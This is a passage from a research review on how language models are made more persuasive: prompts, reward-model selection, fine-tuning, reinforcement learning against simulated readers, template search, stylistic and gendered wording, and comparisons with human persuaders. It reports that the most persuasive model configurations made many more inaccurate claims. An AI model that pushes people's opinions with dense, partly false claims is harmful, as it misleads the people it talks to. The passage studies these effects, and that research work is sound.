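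Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model itself, so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score can reward wording directly. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* mentions a system whose reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and non-repetition. Such a system could score higher by thanking the reader more often, even if this didn't make its replies more persuasive.

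A program can search over templates that fix certain features of the text, such as a template that makes a sentence open with "For example". This gives designers back some of the control they had with hand-written rules.

### The Levers experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on human readers. Some of the same researchers later ran the experiments comparing language models with canvassers and debaters.

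Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three experiments, which covered 707 political issues and 19 models (counting two versions of GPT-4o separately). People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging between two and ten turns with a model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effects are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

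The software randomly gave the model one of eight prompts:

| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Basic | be as persuasive as you can |
| Information | present many facts and much evidence |
| Storytelling | share experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | show that other people agree |
| Moral reframing | connect the position to the person's own values |
| Deep canvassing | draw out the person's views before arguing |
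| Debate | use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | choose freely among the six approaches above |

The information prompt worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both came from research on political persuasion, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing may have done worse because using the first few turns for listening left fewer for arguing.

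To compare training methods, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a small and a large Llama model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations and used it to choose among at least twelve drafts of each reply. They tested each Llama model with fine-tuning alone, with the reward model alone, with both, and with neither.

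Choosing drafts with the reward model added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could have been due to chance. The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The abstract's statement that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% probably refers to this result. On commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

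Tailoring messages to the individual added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. *Successive Training Stages* calls personalisation a decisive factor, citing a 900-person study in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human persuaders without such data. That comparison changes both the persuader and the access to personal data, so it can't show how much the data contributed.

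Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after its initial training. The experiment shows that such training matters, but not which part of it, because OpenAI does not disclose its methods.

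A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its message. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. Most research on individual linguistic features uses single messages, so its results may not apply to a chatbot that can answer objections.

### How much the number of claims explains

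Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this persuasion to claim density, which they call information density. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. They estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

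These percentages are easy to misread. They come from comparing three regressions that predict people's final opinions. The baseline uses only the initial opinion and the experiment. The second adds the number of claims expected in the person's condition, and the third adds the best available prediction of how persuasive that condition is. In effect:

share explained = (R²_claims − R²_baseline) / (R²_best − R²_baseline)

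With invented values of 0.700 for the baseline, 0.711 with claims and 0.725 for the best prediction, the share would be 0.011 / 0.025 = 44%. Claims would still account for only about 1% of the variation in people's final opinions. The published figure therefore describes differences between models, prompts and training methods, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

The relationship between claim density and persuasion is also uncertain. Across prompts, the correlation was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the prompts but not claim density, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also produce longer replies or a more serious tone.

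The reward model is a harder case for the explanation. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for:

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

That is about 15% of the 2.32 points it gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else in the chosen drafts, perhaps better claims, clearer reasoning or more effective wording. Comparing the features of the chosen and rejected drafts would be a good way to look for it.

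### The cost in accuracy

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated as more accurate than inaccurate. The share was lower under some of the most persuasive conditions. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share was 56% with the information prompt and 70% with the others in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

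Training had mixed effects:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. All of those messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the checker's accuracy on the newer models' claims is less certain.

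False claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

A model designed only to persuade may make many false claims, even if its designer did not intend it to. The researchers selected the 500 conversations that they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations.

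### Fine-tuned replies to toxic comments

Fine-tuning did worse still in a study of replies to toxic comments on Reddit. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) configured LLaMA2-13B, an older model, in 36 ways. They fine-tuned some versions on people's replies to hateful or political comments and gave others more context in the prompt.

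About 4,800 people rated the persuasiveness of replies from seven versions of a language model. All four fine-tuned versions scored below the unmodified model. The unmodified model scored somewhat higher when the prompt included earlier messages from the discussion, with or without the commenter's past posts, but only some of these improvements were statistically significant.

Cima and colleagues attribute the failure to the training examples, many of which argue with a comment without addressing its author. The fine-tuned models did the same. In one version, 90.6% of the replies contained no direct request, appeal to a norm or similar sign of moderation, while the unmodified model always included one. Raters may also have preferred the unmodified model's replies because they were longer, averaging 56 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with between 12 and 19 for the fine-tuned models.

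Angry replies got lower persuasiveness ratings than the rest, and replies that expressed trust or anticipation got the highest. The researchers did not vary emotion independently of content. They asked raters whether a reply would persuade the commenter or calm the discussion, so the ratings are guesses about other people's reactions.

The researchers had ranked the versions by automatic measures such as readability and word overlap with the toxic comment. This ranking correlated negatively (−0.43) with the raters' ranking when raters saw the context, so a designer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong version.

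### Training against a simulated reader

Collecting 56,283 conversations with people is beyond most research budgets. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade another language model, which stood in for a human reader. The simulated reader rated its position on a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the persuader earned a reward for moving it towards support.

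They trained the persuader against one reader and tested it on three. The table shows the average movement on the seven-point scale after three rounds, using the better known of their two training methods:

| Simulated reader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Training made the persuader more effective with all three reader models, but the results depended far more on which model was the reader. The untrained persuader moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained one moved Llama. Without a comparable test on people, there is no way to tell which of these models, if any, responds like a person.

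Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts and found that the simulated reader's changes of position were mostly reasonable in direction and size. This makes the simulation plausible, but nobody tried to persuade the 45 people themselves.

The persuaders most often used evidence, credibility and impact, three strategies from the scheme that Chen and Yang developed for requests. This is consistent with the success of the information prompt with human readers, but it shows only which strategies the models used, not which ones persuaded the reader.

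### Searching over templates

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, describe a program that controls the structure of an argument step by step. For each step, it does three things:

1. A controller chooses a subtopic and a discourse structure, such as giving an example or drawing a contrast.
2. A generator writes the step, starting from an opening that the template supplies.
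3. An evaluator scores the unfinished arguments, and the program continues with the best ones.

In an argument for banning single-use plastics, the controller might select "success of existing bans" and "exemplification". The program then inserts "For example", and the language model has to continue from those words, perhaps with California's ban. After at most three steps, the model turns its notes into a finished argument.

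In 1,000 arguments checked by GPT-5 mini, 99.7% of the steps had the chosen structure and 87.8% covered the chosen subtopic. The finished arguments reflected 96.2% of the chosen structures and 93.5% of the chosen subtopics. A designer who wants an example in the second sentence can therefore usually get one, whereas a strategy prompt doesn't guarantee it.

Bamberger and colleagues then tested which choices went with better arguments on five topics. Three language models compared arguments in pairs, which gave each argument a quality score. One regression used only the presence of each choice:

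quality = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is 1 if that structure or subtopic appears anywhere in the argument and 0 otherwise. A second regression added the step where each choice appears, the pairing of structure with subtopic, and which choice follows which. Both regressions adjusted for length, because language models tend to favour long answers.

The second regression predicted the quality of new arguments much better on every topic. This suggests that the position of a feature such as "for example" and the point it introduces, which density doesn't measure, matter more than whether the feature occurs.

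The researchers also used the second regression to pick promising combinations that the program had not tried. The resulting arguments beat randomly chosen ones of the same length in 78.7% of comparisons and the top 5% of the original arguments in 68.0%. A language model was again the judge, so these results show that the program had learned which arguments such models choose.

A check with 288 people suggests that those preferences partly match human ones. On 50 pairs of arguments about plastics, GPT-5 mini agreed with the majority of people 72.0% of the time. Two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, so the judge could hardly have agreed with everyone. The check covered one topic and one judge, and it measured which argument people thought was better, not whether either argument changed anyone's mind.

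The regressions do not establish causes either. The controller chooses each step based on the earlier ones, so a structure may look effective because it tends to follow a strong opening. The method also works only if the program can write the start of the model's reply, which the main commercial services do not allow. The program cannot look anything up, so it cannot check whether the example after "For example" is real.

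### What models write when asked to persuade

Early comparisons found that models and people argue in different styles. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that Carrasco-Farré (2024) found models' arguments more complex and less readable than people's. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Carrasco-Farré also found that the models used more moral language than people did. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much since then.

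*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison. It started with 1,500 persuasive English texts by people, taken from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and ChangeMyView. Four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrased each text and separately rewrote it to make the persuasion subtler or stronger. They also wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary of the original. The researchers call the collection Persuaficial.

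A program measured 196 linguistic features in each text and compared it with the original, using an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = average difference between the paired texts ÷ standard deviation of those differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the model's text has more of the feature in about 84% of pairs. These are some of the largest effects for GPT-4.1 Mini:

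| Feature | Paraphrase | Subtler | Stronger | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different content words, relative to length | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Share of words that are content words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Repeated words | −0.75 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

The model's texts have a more varied vocabulary and more content in each sentence. But most of this difference also appears in the paraphrases, where the model was not told to change the persuasion, so it seems to reflect how the model writes in general. Modzelewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate the model's general style from the effect of instructions to change the persuasion.

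Other features depend more clearly on the instruction. When told to be subtle, the models used "might" and plain statements more often than people did. When told to strengthen the persuasion, they used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best". In new texts, three of the four models used many more commands, with effects between 0.89 and 1.25. One of the three, Gemma 3, also used far fewer connectives of cause and purpose (−0.89).

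These choices follow a common idea of what persuasive writing looks like, but the evidence from readers for that idea is mixed. Commands can provoke reactance, for instance, and hedges can disguise the attempt to persuade but also weaken the claim. The study did not measure how the texts affected readers.

It did measure whether language models could tell persuasive texts from others. The score combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that are persuasive, with recall R, the share of persuasive texts that get flagged:

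F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

On average, scores were 9.75% higher for new texts than for human-written ones, 5.33% higher for strengthened texts, and 20.42% lower for subtle texts. On news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for human-written texts, 0.90 for new texts and 0.40 for subtle ones.

Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that flagged every text would have an F₁ of 0.67 (P = 0.5, R = 1). The four detectors did no better than this on people's ChangeMyView comments, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. One possible reason the scores dropped for subtle texts is that the models, in toning them down, left less persuasion to detect. However, annotators judged nearly all of a sample of the models' texts to be persuasive and in line with the instructions, which is some evidence against this explanation.

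### Different wording for women and men

A model's wording can also depend on incidental details in the user's request. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as requests for a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They used 150 requests for messages and 150 for arguments on political issues.

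GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 categories, including politeness, directness, emotional appeal and appeal to reason. It scored each difference from −3 to 3, then scored it again with the texts in the opposite order. The final score was:

ε = ½(a − b)

Here a and b are the scores for the two orders. If the judge gives 2 in the first order and −1 in the second, the result is 1.5. If the judge always favoured whichever text came first by the same amount, the result would be zero.

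All the models generally wrote more polite, affectionate and emotional texts for women, with more emphasis on relationships. Their texts for men were more direct, relied more on reasons and put more emphasis on achievement. For example, when Llama 3.3 wrote two invitations to learn a language together, the one for a brother mentioned careers and a new skill, while the one for a sister mentioned quality time.

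GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many requests for political arguments aimed at one gender that the researchers left them out of that test. All 13 models wrote the personal messages.

Human annotators who read Llama 3.3's texts saw the same broad difference as the judge. Replacing words such as "man" and "woman" in those texts with neutral ones hardly changed the judge's results, so those words alone did not explain them. In a smaller test in 15 other languages, GPT-5 mini showed similar patterns.

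Pauli and colleagues did not test which version persuades women or men better. Their result still matters for studies of wording that use generated texts, because a model asked for one message to women and another to men may also change the politeness and the reasons. Any difference in response could then come from the text rather than the audience.

The stated purpose of a message also affected its style. Some requests included a sincere reason ("because I want to spend quality time together") and others a pretended one ("pretending that I want to"). Across the models, messages with a pretended reason tended to be more emotional and playful, and those with a sincere reason more formal, though some models showed no difference.

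### Models compared with human persuaders

Despite these differences in style, models and people seemed about equally persuasive in the early experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The average difference was g = 0.02, or two hundredths of a standard deviation in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

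The results behind that average varied a lot, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than sampling error. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the format and the topic together, language models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, by about 0.49 standard deviations. But they estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so this difference could easily be noise.

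Experiments in 2026 have made the finding of no average difference between models and humans out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and seven used single messages. Newer models have since been more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in live conversations, but they did not outperform the debaters when their replies were limited to human length and speed. The best guess for short messages may therefore still be that models and humans are about equally persuasive.
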